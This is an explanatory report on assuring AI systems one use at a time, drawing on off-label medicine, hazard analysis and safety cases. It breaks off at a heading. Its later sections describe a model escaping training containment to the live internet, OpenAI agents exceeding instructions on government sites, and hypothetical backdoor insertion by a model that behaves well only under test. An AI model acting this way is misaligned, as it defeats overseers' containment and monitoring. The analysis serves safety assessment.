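In Britain, the National Commission that advises the MHRA on regulating AI in healthcare proposed staged authorisation in September 2026. Under staged authorisation, a product first receives a limited approval, which is widened as evidence accumulates, much as Waymo added cities. This approach also allows a product to launch with some uncertainty, but it limits how many patients are exposed while the evidence is still thin.

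In a pilot that began in January 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from Doctronic to perform a very narrow task, renewing existing prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. A doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, so the system mainly has to detect changes, such as a pregnancy or a new medicine that interacts with the old one. Under the launch plan, doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If they found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident only that the error rate in that class was below about 1.2%.

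## What does off-label medicine show about limits that users cross?

Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, American doctors may lawfully prescribe it for others, and they often do. Because drug makers have stated narrow uses for decades while doctors went beyond them, medicine offers the best record of how leakage affects patients and the makers' behaviour.

### A rule for sellers

American law restricts the maker of a drug or device but leaves the doctor largely free. According to the FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025), a company may not distribute a product that it intends for an unapproved use, even if the agency has approved the product for another use. The FDA infers the company's intention from labels, advertisements, sales claims and any other relevant evidence. A company may be breaking the law if its sales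 representative tells a doctor that an epilepsy drug also works for migraine, but no one breaks the law if the doctor reads about that use in a journal and prescribes the drug. Under a rule that the agency clarified in 2021, a company does not intend a new use merely because it knows that doctors prescribe its product for that use.

Doctors have this freedom because patients differ from the people in trials. Some have diseases with no approved treatment, and others have tried every approved drug without success. A doctor can judge one patient's case, and does so under a state licence and at the risk of a malpractice suit. Lawmakers could have restricted doctors as well. Federal law allows vets to use a drug outside its label only under certain conditions.

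### Why a second use stays unapproved

To add a disease to a drug's label, the maker generally has to run new trials and submit another application. *Repurposing existing drugs for new uses* (Sahragardjoonegani, Beall and colleagues, 2021) followed 197 drugs that the FDA approved from 1997 onwards and that later faced generic competition. Only 64 gained another approved use after launch. Of the 116 uses added, three came after a generic version arrived.

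The government tries to reward such work with three years of exclusive rights to the new use, or seven for a rare disease. Those rights are hard to enforce because doctors can prescribe a generic copy for the protected use. But generics explain only part of the shortfall. The researchers' model predicts that removing the effect of generics would have raised the number of new uses from 116 to 134.

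A maker may also prefer not to find out whether its drug works for an off-label use. Suppose a company earns $40 million a year from sales of its drug for a disease not on the label. *The Market-Expanding Role of Regulatory Approval in Medicine* (Berger, Chandra and Garthwaite, 2026) found that approval raises a drug's use in the newly approved disease by 25% within a year, so a successful trial might bring in another $10 million annually. At a typical cost of $19 million, the trial would pay for itself in about two years. But a failed trial might halve the existing sales, a loss of $20 million a year. If success and failure are equally likely, the company should expect running the trial to reduce its sales by $5 million a year, on top of the trial's cost.

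The antidepressant trazodone illustrates the problem. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) estimates that Americans filled about 24 million prescriptions for it in 2019. At least 85% were off-label, mostly for insomnia. Patients and insurers spent about $195 million on trazodone for insomnia that year, ten times the $19 million that the paper gives as the cost of a trial. Yet experts still disagree about whether it works. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises against it, while two systematic reviews concluded that it is effective. Trazodone is already generic, so a company that paid for a convincing trial would share any extra sales with its competitors.

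### Starting small on purpose

Some drug makers appear to plan for off-label use from the start. *Beyond the Label* (Gupta and Kao, 2024) gives the example of Remicade, which Janssen first took to the FDA for severe Crohn's disease, although it had already done well in trials for rheumatoid arthritis, a much larger market. Crohn's qualified for government incentives for rare diseases, and doctors later used the drug for arthritis and several other conditions.

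To see whether this was a pattern, Gupta and Kao examined cancer drugs approved between 1978 and 2016. Companies tended to begin their trials in common cancers but to seek their first approvals in rarer ones. Gupta and Kao then estimated where else doctors might use each drug, based on genetic mutations that different cancers share. A drug approved for breast cancer, for instance, may also work on ovarian tumours with the same mutations. After the researchers added these potential off-label patients, the earliest approvals had the largest total markets.

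By a rough calculation, a company that starts with a small market instead of a large one can begin selling 7.9 months sooner and gain $99.6 million from cheaper trials and earlier revenue. Gupta and Kao caution that their estimates do not establish cause. A company might also start with a rare cancer because its patients have few alternatives or respond especially well. But the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in science, market conditions and patents. They also found that trials in the likely off-label diseases were less often randomised and controlled.

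The saving in this case comes partly from a narrow claim needing less evidence, as it did for the bone-age reader. The rest isn't a saving in assurance, because the company also expects to sell to patients outside the claim, and nobody has done the assurance for them.

### How much use falls outside the label

Estimates of off-label use vary with the method. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) examined 160 commonly prescribed drugs using a 2001 national survey that links drugs to diagnoses. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) followed adults at primary-care clinics in Quebec, and The Rheumatologist reports the study's off-label shares. *Off‑label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2024) pooled 45 studies of children in hospital from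 around the world.

The most recent broad estimate comes from *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025), which analysed about 1.6 million American prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 using two tests. Under the narrow test, a use is on-label only if the drug is approved for the condition recorded for that prescription. Under the broad test, approval for any condition the patient has is enough. If a patient with depression and insomnia takes trazodone, which is approved for depression, to sleep, the use is therefore off-label under the narrow test and on-label under the broad one. Both tests cover only the disease, so they miss drugs given at an unapproved dose or to a child younger than the label allows.

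| Prescriptions studied | Source | Off-label | Share of off-label use without strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 common drugs, US, 2001 | Radley and colleagues | 21% | 73% |
| Adults in primary care, Quebec, 2005–2009 | Eguale and colleagues | 12% | 81% |
| Outpatients, US, 2016–2021 | Blankart and Lichtenberg | 25% (broad test) or 44% (narrow) | Not measured |
| Children in hospital, worldwide, 1990–2023 | Yuan and colleagues | 56%, including unlicensed drugs | Not measured |

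Averages hide large differences between drugs. In the 2001 survey, 83% of gabapentin use was off-label (gabapentin is an epilepsy drug). For psychiatric drugs, only 4% of off-label use had strong scientific support, according to a summary by the federal health-research agency AHRQ.

Drugs that relieve a common symptom seem to be used off-label most often. Kesselheim, Myers and colleagues (2012), in *The Prevalence and Cost of Unapproved Uses of Top-Selling Orphan Drugs*, studied older patients in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The FDA had approved a lidocaine patch for the nerve pain that can follow shingles, but 82% of its use was for other patients, most of whom had another kind of pain. The cancer drug imatinib, which treats a few distinct tumours and leukaemias, was used off-label in only 39% of cases. Doctors who had seen the patch relieve one kind of pain could easily imagine it relieving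 another. A general-purpose AI model is an extreme case, because a user who has seen it summarise a contract can imagine it doing almost any other task with text.

### Harm and benefit

The Quebec study gives the best evidence on harm. According to The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown*, doctors in Quebec must record the reason for every new prescription, information that researchers elsewhere often lack. Eguale and colleagues followed 46,021 patients and 151,305 new prescriptions, and counted the adverse events that doctors recorded.

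| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 months of treatment | Risk compared with on-label use, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 |
| Off-label with strong evidence | Not given in the abstract | 1.10 |

The 95% confidence interval for off-label use with strong evidence ran from 0.88 to 1.38, so the study found no clear increase in adverse drug events for those uses but could not rule out a moderate one. The increase for off-label uses without strong evidence may be partly due to differences in the patients. A specialist quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* said that people treated off-label are likely to be more vulnerable to side effects, which may be why drug companies left them out of trials.

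These rates are reassuring when put into the earlier leakage formula. The rate for all prescriptions together was 13.2, only about 6% above the on-label rate, because off-label use was a small share of the total and its rate was less than double. Even if every prescription had been off-label, the overall rate would have been 19.7, only 58% above the on-label rate.

But a count of side effects leaves out the harm from drugs that don't work. The FDA lists this among the indirect harms of unapproved uses, because a patient on an ineffective drug may lose the chance of an effective one. The count can also miss diseases that the drug causes but that develop slowly or are already common, when doctors don't attribute them to the drug. Doctors once prescribed hormone therapy, approved for symptoms of menopause, to prevent heart disease. A randomised trial eventually showed that it increased heart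 disease and breast cancer. Doctors also gave aspirin to healthy older people to prevent heart attacks, until a trial found that it increased major bleeding and had no net benefit.

Other off-label uses have helped patients. Eye doctors used the cancer drug Avastin to treat macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, although its maker had not sought approval for that use. The US National Institutes of Health paid for a trial, which found that Avastin preserved sight about as well as Lucentis, an approved and far more expensive drug.

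Children and people with rare cancers would lose most from a strict ban on off-label prescribing. Researchers have often left children out of trials for safety reasons, so many drugs have no approved use in children. *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population*, a review of studies from 2012 to 2022, found off-label shares ranging from 3.3% outside clinics in Italy to 94% in a neonatal intensive-care unit in Ireland. At one large children's cancer centre, 22% of patients with a recorded drug-treatment plan between 2012 and 2017 received a targeted drug off-label, according to *Off‐label prescribing of targeted anticancer therapy at a large pediatric cancer center*. These figures are better evidence of need than of benefit, because they don't measure how the children fared.

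Treatment guidelines are somewhat better evidence of benefit, because experts have reviewed the use. *Diminishing clinical impact for post-approval cancer clinical trials* examined 21 cancer drugs and found 78 off-label uses that a leading set of American guidelines recommended. Fifty-one of these were for rare cancers, where a company would struggle to recruit enough patients for a large trial or to recover the trial's cost.

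### Fines, free speech and insurers

Prosecutors have punished drug makers heavily for promoting unapproved uses. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, a record according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History*. A Pfizer subsidiary pleaded guilty to a felony for promoting the painkiller Bextra for uses and doses that the FDA had declined to approve because of safety concerns. The total included a criminal fine of $1.195 billion and $1 billion to settle civil claims about Bextra and three other drugs, according to JURIST's *Pfizer settles health care fraud suit for record $2.3 billion* (2009). In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion. The charges included promoting the antidepressant Paxil for children, for whom the FDA had not approved it.

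These sums look smaller relative to the companies' sales. Pfizer's revenue in 2008 was about $48 billion, so its settlement equaled less than three weeks of revenue.

Later in 2012 a federal appeals court weakened the ban itself. In *United States v. Caronia*, the court overturned the conviction of a sales representative who had promoted Xyrem, a narcolepsy drug, for other conditions. Two of the three judges held that the government could not prosecute drug makers or their representatives simply for speech promoting a lawful off-label use. The ruling does not protect false or misleading claims, and it binds only the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

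The FDA's 2025 guidance describes how companies can discuss unapproved uses without promoting them. They may send prescribers journal articles, clinical guidelines or textbook chapters, along with their own presentations of that material, if the science is sound and they make the recommended disclosures. The agency would not treat such a communication alone as evidence of a new intended use. The guidance has yet to take effect. A March 2026 copy of the FDA page still marked it "not for current implementation", pending a White House budget office decision on the information companies are asked to provide.

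Stopping promotion may not stop much off-label use. AstraZeneca paid $520 million over its promotion of the antipsychotic Seroquel. But ITIF's *How Off-Label Use of Medicines Drives Health Care Use and Disability* (2023) cites a 2018 study by Shapiro, which found that sales visits to doctors did not substantially increase off-label prescribing of the drug. If anything, the visits shifted prescribing towards approved uses. The study covers only one drug and one form of promotion. Still, if doctors mostly find new uses through colleagues, journals and their own patients, stopping the maker from promoting them would leave those main sources in place.

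Insurers have more power over off-label use because they can refuse to pay for it. In May 2004 Pennsylvania's drug programme for older people began requiring doctors to confirm an approved use before it would pay for the lidocaine patch. Off-label use there dropped substantially, while it kept rising in New Jersey's programme, which had no such rule. Kesselheim and colleagues studied only one drug and did not run an experiment, but the contrast between the states makes a coincidence less likely.

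Insurers do not always check whether a prescription is off-label. They paid pharmacies $10.66 for a typical off-label trazodone prescription and $9.64 for an on-label one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Questioning a doctor about a $10 prescription could easily cost more than it saves. Warnings may be even less effective at limiting off-label use. Blankart and Lichtenberg cite a study of drugs that stimulate red-blood-cell production, in which changes to labels and policy did not reduce prescribing for unsupported uses.

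### Devices: when no alarm looks like good news

Users of medical software can cross a limit without realising it. In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to hospitals, the FDA warned about software that checks brain scans of possible stroke patients for blocked arteries. The software is meant for triage. It flags suspicious scans so that a specialist reads them sooner, and the specialist still reads all the others. Reports from hospitals suggested that some staff did not know this and might be relying on the software for diagnosis.

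Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a blocked artery, and the software flags 90 of those. If staff use it only for triage, as intended, the other ten patients wait their normal turn, but if staff treat the absence of a flag as an all-clear, those ten may go untreated. The software makes the same errors either way, but they do far more harm outside the intended use. The FDA also noted that some programs examine only certain arteries, so even a program that made no errors on those would leave the others unchecked.

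The agency tried to fix the problem by reminding hospitals of the intended use and working with manufacturers to spread the message. In July 2023 it added a study of real-world performance to the letter but left the letter's recommendations unchanged. The letter gives no figure for how often staff misused the software, so readers can't tell from it whether the reminder helped.

Makers' marketing can also make it unclear what the FDA has cleared. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the marketing of 119 software-heavy devices with their public clearance summaries. For 15 of them (12.6%), the maker's website advertised AI or used related terms, although the summary did not mention AI and the device was not on the FDA's list of AI devices. For another eight, the marketing used vaguer words such as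 "smart".

This is limited evidence of off-label promotion, because the mismatch concerned how the device works. Clark and colleagues did not count uses outside the cleared purpose or suggest that the devices were unsafe. Some summaries may also have been incomplete. The summary for UpDoc, the insulin app, does not mention the language model that its maker advertises. Buyers may still assume that the FDA has examined a feature when nothing in the public record shows that it did.

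### How well the comparison fits general-purpose AI

Like a drug, a general-purpose model can do more than its maker claims, and the claim alone doesn't stop people from using it in other ways. But medicine has controls on users that an ordinary chatbot lacks.

The most important safeguard is the licensed prescriber. Most patients cannot buy trazodone until somebody trained has considered their case and taken responsibility. Doctors still prescribe off-label. In the interviews reported by *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses*, 63 of 70 said they did, and about half of the doctors did so regularly. They can reject the worst uses, but it is hard to measure how well they do this. Blankart and Lichtenberg found that 49% of off-label prescriptions went to patients with a condition that made the drug inadvisable, compared with 56% of on-label ones. The difference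 might reflect careful doctors, but patients with many illnesses are also more likely to match both a drug's approved uses and its warnings, which could raise the on-label figure.

Nobody needs a prescriber's permission to ask a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine. An employer can restore some of that control by giving a model only to trained staff, but they may still go beyond their competence. One of the 42 people surveyed in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (Smith and Ives, 2025) raised this worry about approved clinical AI, and expected less experienced staff to use systems meant to assist experts.

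Payment offers little help in enforcing limits on chatbot use. Pennsylvania could check the reason for a prescription because the programme paid for each one and the doctor had a diagnosis to report. A chatbot subscriber can ask about tax and then about chest pain at no extra cost, and no third party reviews either question. The company running the model could refuse the second question, but unlike an insurer, it does not save money each time it refuses an unsuitable use.

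AI companies could keep better records of what users do than medicine does. Hospitals and manufacturers must report certain harms from medical devices, and doctors can report others, but these reports are little help in estimating how often people use a product outside its limits. A company that runs a model on its own servers can, subject to privacy rules, store the text of requests and check a sample to estimate directly how often users go outside the limits. It would still have trouble learning about harm, because a user who follows bad advice may not notice the harm or report it. If people can download the model and run it themselves, the company can't see those requests either.

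A drug's fixed composition makes off-label use safer. Trazodone is the same molecule whether the patient is depressed or sleepless, so doctors can draw on decades of experience of its side effects. Some of the evidence for one use applies to another, though the FDA rightly warns that it does not guarantee safety. A language model's accuracy in summarising letters is a much weaker guide to the errors it makes when recommending a dose, and a new version may behave differently at both tasks. But software has the advantage that its maker can correct or disable a function for every user within hours.

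New uses also spread faster than anyone can test them. Kadiyala and colleagues cite research showing that up to 43% of prescriptions are off-label within six months of a drug's approval. A doctor needs a plausible reason and a suitable patient to try a new use, but an AI user can try a new task in seconds and post the successful prompt online. A proper trial of that task might take a year or more.

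These differences suggest that the medical precedent fits a hospital's X-ray software fairly well, because professionals operate it, somebody can inspect the setting where it is used, and it does only one kind of thing. Use outside its intended limits might have effects like those in Quebec, where a modest share of off-label use raised the overall rate of side effects only slightly. The precedent is much less reassuring about an open-ended chatbot, which could cause a wider range of harms and has fewer people in a position to prevent them.

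Off-label medicine supports stating a limit and testing the use inside it, even when users remain free to go further. Berger and colleagues found that doctors prescribed more of a drug for a disease once the FDA had approved that use, and they attribute the rise to greater demand rather than easier payment by insurers. Doctors evidently treat approval as information, and some hold back without it. A hospital choosing between AI products might respond the same way if it can see which tasks the evidence covers.

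The strongest lesson from off-label medicine is that makers should not profit from a limit they expect users to ignore. *Patterns and predictors of off-label prescription of psychiatric drugs* suggests that regulators should require information about expected off-label use when they first review a drug. Under a similar rule for AI, a company seeking approval for a medical note-taker would have to estimate how often doctors will ask it for a diagnosis and explain what will happen when they do. If the company expected many such requests, it would have to block them or test the answers, and would lose part of the saving that made the narrow claim attractive.

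## Can a general-purpose model be assured one use at a time?

A company that builds a medical note-taker on a general-purpose model can write down what its product is for. The model's developer can't easily do that, because it supplies the same model to hospitals, banks, schools and any other paying customer. In 2023 Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, proposed that assessors examine each use of such a model separately instead of waiting for a way to assess it in general. Her proposal works well for everyday mistakes made by a product in use, but it helps less with harms that start before anyone has approved a use or that come from people who ignore the approval.

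### Why a model alone has no hazard list

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) begins by noting that AI developers often call a model safe if it does what people intended. Safety engineers would call that meeting a requirement, and a system can meet every requirement and still hurt someone. For example, a self-driving car might be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. Engineers then have to add a safety requirement that the car must not cross into a lane if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

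As the bone-age reader example showed, analysts can't finish a list of a system's hazards without knowing where it will be used, and a general-purpose model has no specified setting. Khlaaf argues that the number of possible applications, each with its own risks, has made the safety of these models intractable to evaluate. She points to aviation, where authorities certify a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. She recommends that assessors define an operational design domain (ODD) for one application, assess the risks inside it, and repeat the process for the next application. She considers it unproductive to assume that somebody must first work out how to evaluate a model for every conceivable task.

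Most of this is ordinary safety engineering, and it is hard to fault for harms that depend on the setting. But testers can still learn something useful about a model by itself, however many possible uses it has. They can find out whether it writes working malware before anyone has named a use for it, just as toxicologists can establish that chlorine is poisonous without knowing which factory will buy it.

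### One deployment, worked through

Road types and weather are mostly irrelevant to a language model, so Khlaaf proposes five new categories for an AI system's ODD. The table applies them to a hypothetical product that uses a general-purpose model to turn a hospital's ward notes into discharge letters for patients' family doctors.

| Category | In the invented letter-writer | Example of a hazard |
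|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | Human health: letters for adults leaving surgical wards | The letter omits the date for stopping a blood thinner |
| Users and other people involved | A junior doctor who checks and signs, the family doctor, the patient | The junior doctor signs forty letters at the end of a shift without reading them |
| Vector (where in the system trouble can arise) | Ward notes, the model, the screen, the supplier's updates | An update changes how the model expands drug abbreviations |
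| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race and others | Notes taken through an interpreter are shorter, so the letters leave more out |
| Assets | Patient records, staff time, money | Records reach the supplier's servers without permission |

For each hazard, the assessors record its triggers and possible consequences, and give it an index that combines severity with frequency. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic, which includes death) to 4, and frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). A patient who takes a blood thinner for too long could bleed to death, so the missing date has severity 1. Suppose the hospital's tests find the date missing from one letter in 200. Khlaaf classes rates between one in 1,000 and one in ten as occasional (C), so the entry is 1C. The engineers might then have conventional software copy the drug list from the prescribing system instead of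 letting the model write it. If the rate drops to one letter in 20,000, the entry improves to 1D or 1E, and the assessors decide whether that is good enough.

The same model in a homework tutor might also leave out a date, but the result would be a wrong answer about the Battle of Hastings. The tutor also has hazards of its own, such as a child telling it about abuse at home. An assessor who had already assessed the letter-writer would have to write most of the tutor's list of hazards from scratch.

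Khlaaf's category for people also covers the role of the human in the loop. She lists nine possible roles, including correcting errors, slowing a process down and carrying responsibility. If the hospital counts on the junior doctor to correct errors, it needs evidence that doctors in that position do so. It shouldn't count the doctor's signature as a safeguard if the signature only shows who is responsible.

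Frequency is the hardest column to fill in. Khlaaf leaves it out of scope because engineers have no accepted way to predict how often a machine-learning model will fail. In one of her examples, an image classifier misses skin cancer on non-white skin because its training data represented such patients poorly. She rates this hazard as critical and probable but gives no measured rate. Testing a single application, as the hospital did, is one way to measure that rate.

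Assessors also have no clear point at which to stop. Khlaaf asks them to go through every category and subcategory and consider how they interact. Her lists contain eight kinds of people, six main vectors, 19 protected characteristics and seven assets, which makes 6,384 combinations for a single application. Most of these would be empty and an experienced team would skip them, but deciding which ones to skip still takes judgment.

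### Other ways to bound the claim

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, by 96 experts, focused on general-purpose models and technical ways to reduce their risks. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, replied that nobody can establish safety by examining a model alone, because safety is a property of the whole system of software, people and procedures around it. Reliable components don't guarantee safety and aren't always necessary for it. Accurate face recognition, for example, can reliably help its operators marginalise a group. Aviation can tolerate weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong because pilots receive live measurements and train for sudden changes.

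Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that in many safety-critical settings the logical choice may be a simpler model or another solution. The forecasting example partly weakens this advice. If the right surroundings can make an unreliable forecast safe to use, they might do the same for a general-purpose model that drafts letters. Dobbe's conclusion would then hold for the model on its own, but not for every product that contains one.

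A safety case can also rest directly on those surroundings. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes both capability-based and constraint-based safety claims. A capability-based claim might be that the model cannot carry out a cyberattack. A constraint-based claim rests on limits to the system's tools, access or goals. The hospital could claim, for example, that the letter-writer cannot send a letter to the wrong person, because it has no email tool and can only place a draft on the doctor's screen. Engineers can check most of that claim by inspecting conventional software. The claim stays true when a more capable model replaces the old one, as long as the new model can't break out of the software around it.

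At the chip company Nvidia, restricting a model's scope can lower its official risk level. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes rules for scoring each AI product from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy. The highest of the three scores sets the risk level. A model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities gets a 5 even if the customer only wants it for a shop. Ordinary safety measures can't lower the level, so the perception software in a self-driving vehicle would stay at 3 even if it never made a mistake. But staff can lower a 5 to a 4 by testing the model within a well-defined operational design domain (ODD) and then using technical restrictions, not just a warning in the manual, to limit it to those conditions.

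Restricting a product so that it falls to level 4 instead of level 5 reduces the assurance work only modestly, because Nvidia requires a detailed risk assessment at both levels. An independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, has to approve the assessment at level 5, while the head of the business unit can approve it at level 4. The restriction therefore removes an independent check and leaves the decision to someone who may have an interest in selling the product.

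Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) applied the idea to AI as a whole. Drexler argued that developers could provide very capable AI as "comprehensive AI services" rather than as a single agent with broad goals. These services would be a large collection of systems, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, and some would develop new services. Assessors could then examine one service at a time. Since 2019, though, companies have built many of their products on a few general models. The letter-writer and the tutor could therefore share the same abilities and faults, even though they may look like separate services.

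Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, which the state-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched in 2024, set out to replace much of the testing with proof. Under the original plan, researchers would write a mathematical model of one part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and specify what must never happen. A powerful AI system would propose a way to run the grid, with a proof that the proposal met the specification or that its chance of failure was below some limit. A much simpler program would check the proof before the proposal was used. The AI system itself could be general-purpose, but the guarantee would cover only what the mathematical model included, and a hospital ward is far harder to model than an electricity grid.

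### Many uses, one model

Assessing every application separately could become very expensive unless assessors can reuse evidence about the shared model. Let m be the cost of the evidence about the model, a the further cost of assessing one application, and N the number of applications. If every maker starts from nothing, the total is N(m + a). If one body of evidence about the model serves them all, the total is

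m + Na.

Suppose the work on the model takes 1,000 person-days and each application takes another 200. Ten makers working separately would need 12,000 person-days. If they shared the evidence about the model, they would need 3,000, or 300 each. With 100 applications, each maker would need 210 person-days, 200 of them for its own product.

Some evidence about a model carries over more easily to other products, such as the origin of its training data, the languages in which it performs poorly, and the kinds of hostile prompt that defeat it. The rate at which it drops dates from discharge letters does not, because testers have to measure it on the mix of cases a hospital will supply. Railways already divide the work this way, with a generic safety case for the equipment and a separate acceptance for each installation. The FDA's suggested "master files" would similarly let device makers draw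 on a model developer's records.

Model updates threaten this saving. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and may change without notice, so an application's owner cannot freeze the version assessors approved. If the supplier changes the model four times a year and the ten makers have to repeat all their work each time, even the shared approach takes 12,000 person-days a year. The makers could avoid some of this work by testing which old results still hold, or by paying the supplier to keep the approved version available.

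They also need the supplier's cooperation. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, note that many open-source language models would count as "software of unknown provenance" under the standard for medical software. A device maker has to analyse such software before relying on it, and can't do so properly without documents from the developer. The paper calls for new rules requiring developers to supply them.

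### When the question changes the use

European medical-device rules expect a maker to state the intended use first, then estimate the risks, reduce them and monitor what remains. Onitiu and colleagues also argue, more fundamentally, that makers can't work out the hazards of a language model, even one specialised for medicine, from its stated use, because the user's questions keep changing what the product does.

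Their example is an invented program that helps general practitioners decide whether to refer a patient for suspected lung cancer. The doctor uploads the patient's notes and a chest X-ray and types a question. The stated use covers patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms, and excludes emergency care. One doctor asks for a report on possible cancer. Another asks the program to rule out a lung abscess, and the program assesses cancer, abscess and empyema (a collection of pus around the lung) as possible diagnoses. The second doctor is now using it for lung disease in general, perhaps without noticing that this is outside the stated use.

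The maker may then create new problems by trying to fix old ones. Suppose evaluators find that the program sometimes invents symptoms that are not in the notes and diagnoses empyema from them. The maker can't say how often this will happen because it depends on what doctors ask, so it ranks the error by severity alone. The product looks unusable if every invention is treated as a potential death, but treating inventions as minor may mean overlooking a fatal one. Training the model on more cases of empyema might improve its answers about empyema, a topic outside the stated use, without stopping it from inventing symptoms.

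Onitiu and colleagues recommend that makers decide a model's intended use after testing what it can do. A maker would choose a broad type of task, such as answering questions, and test the model with different users and wordings. It would use the results to decide which questions the product is for and how doctors should phrase them. It would then record which errors remain and why they are tolerable for those questions, and monitor the product after release.

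Their argument is conceptual, with no measurements from a real product, and much of it depends on the doctor being able to type any question. If the program offered only a button marked "check for suspected lung cancer", nobody could ask it about an abscess, though it might still invent symptoms. They also worry that models will pick up new uses by adapting to what users tell them. This is less serious if the maker has fixed the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, because the model may adapt during one consultation but won't keep the change for the next. Working backward is compatible with Khlaaf's proposal, since the maker still ends up with one use and a risk assessment for it. But it costs more, because the maker has to examine some of what the narrow claim was supposed to let it ignore.

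### Harms that don't depend on the approved use

A criminal who gets past the filters on a homework tutor may be able to use whatever abilities the underlying model has, including any that help with a cyberattack, even though the tutor was approved only for homework. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters or any of the conditions in the hospital's safety case. Khlaaf's lists include the trained model and other assets that need protection. But when the supplier holds the weights, the hospital can't reduce the risk of theft by assessing its letter-writer more carefully.

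A use limit also gives little protection against a model that misbehaves within its permitted task. A coding assistant approved for writing login software could add a backdoor without going outside its ODD. Testing might not reveal this, because a model that recognised tests could behave well only during them. The rule that 30,000 clean trials support a bound of one failure in 10,000 holds only if the system behaves the same way in testing as in use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites the possibility that models might hide dangerous abilities or get round restrictions as one reason why AI companies can't simply learn from accidents as older industries did.

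A much milder case came to light in September 2026. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they found already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Removing the agents' ability to post would have prevented this, but a rule about which sites they could search would not have.

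One flaw can also affect many deployments at once. Suppose 1,000 products run on the same model, and assessors have correctly found that each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, an average of one product fails each year. If they all stem from one flaw in the model, nothing happens in most years, but about once in 1,000 years every product fails together. The average is the same, but a health service that could replace one faulty product might not cope with losing all of them. The International AI Safety Report lists such single points of failure as a systemic risk. Somebody has to assess the combined exposure across products, which no individual maker is in a position to do.

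### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

Harm can also begin before a model has any approved use. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training a model on a search task in which it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. The model got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tested the system with simulated attacks. The wider pause came hours after OpenAI's 25 September disclosure about the federal websites, according to Condon, and was its second in three months. Training had resumed by 24 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training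 after security overhaul* (2026).

Limiting customers' use could not have helped, because no customer was involved. OpenAI did have a safety case for the training and explained which part of it had failed: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

In form, this was the kind of bounded claim that Khlaaf recommends. OpenAI had stated the conditions under which it considered training safe, but those conditions didn't hold. Her method can also cover training if assessors treat a training run as another application with its own people, vectors and assets. One of her example hazards is mental distress among workers who label hateful text while a model is still in training. The incident therefore shows that a developer can't wait for an approved use before making and testing bounded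 claims, not that such claims are useless during development. A training run may also be unusually hard to keep within bounds, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing its task, and access to live websites could help with a search task.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied its assessment process to released models and only sometimes to internal use. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities keep emerging, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

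By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had cut off frontier training from the live internet and set its strongest models to test the containment continually. A central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. xAI applies its risk process to partly trained models as well as finished ones, according to its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). By assessing a model at each stage, these companies cover the period before release, which assessments of customers' products leave out.

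### Assessing what a model can do

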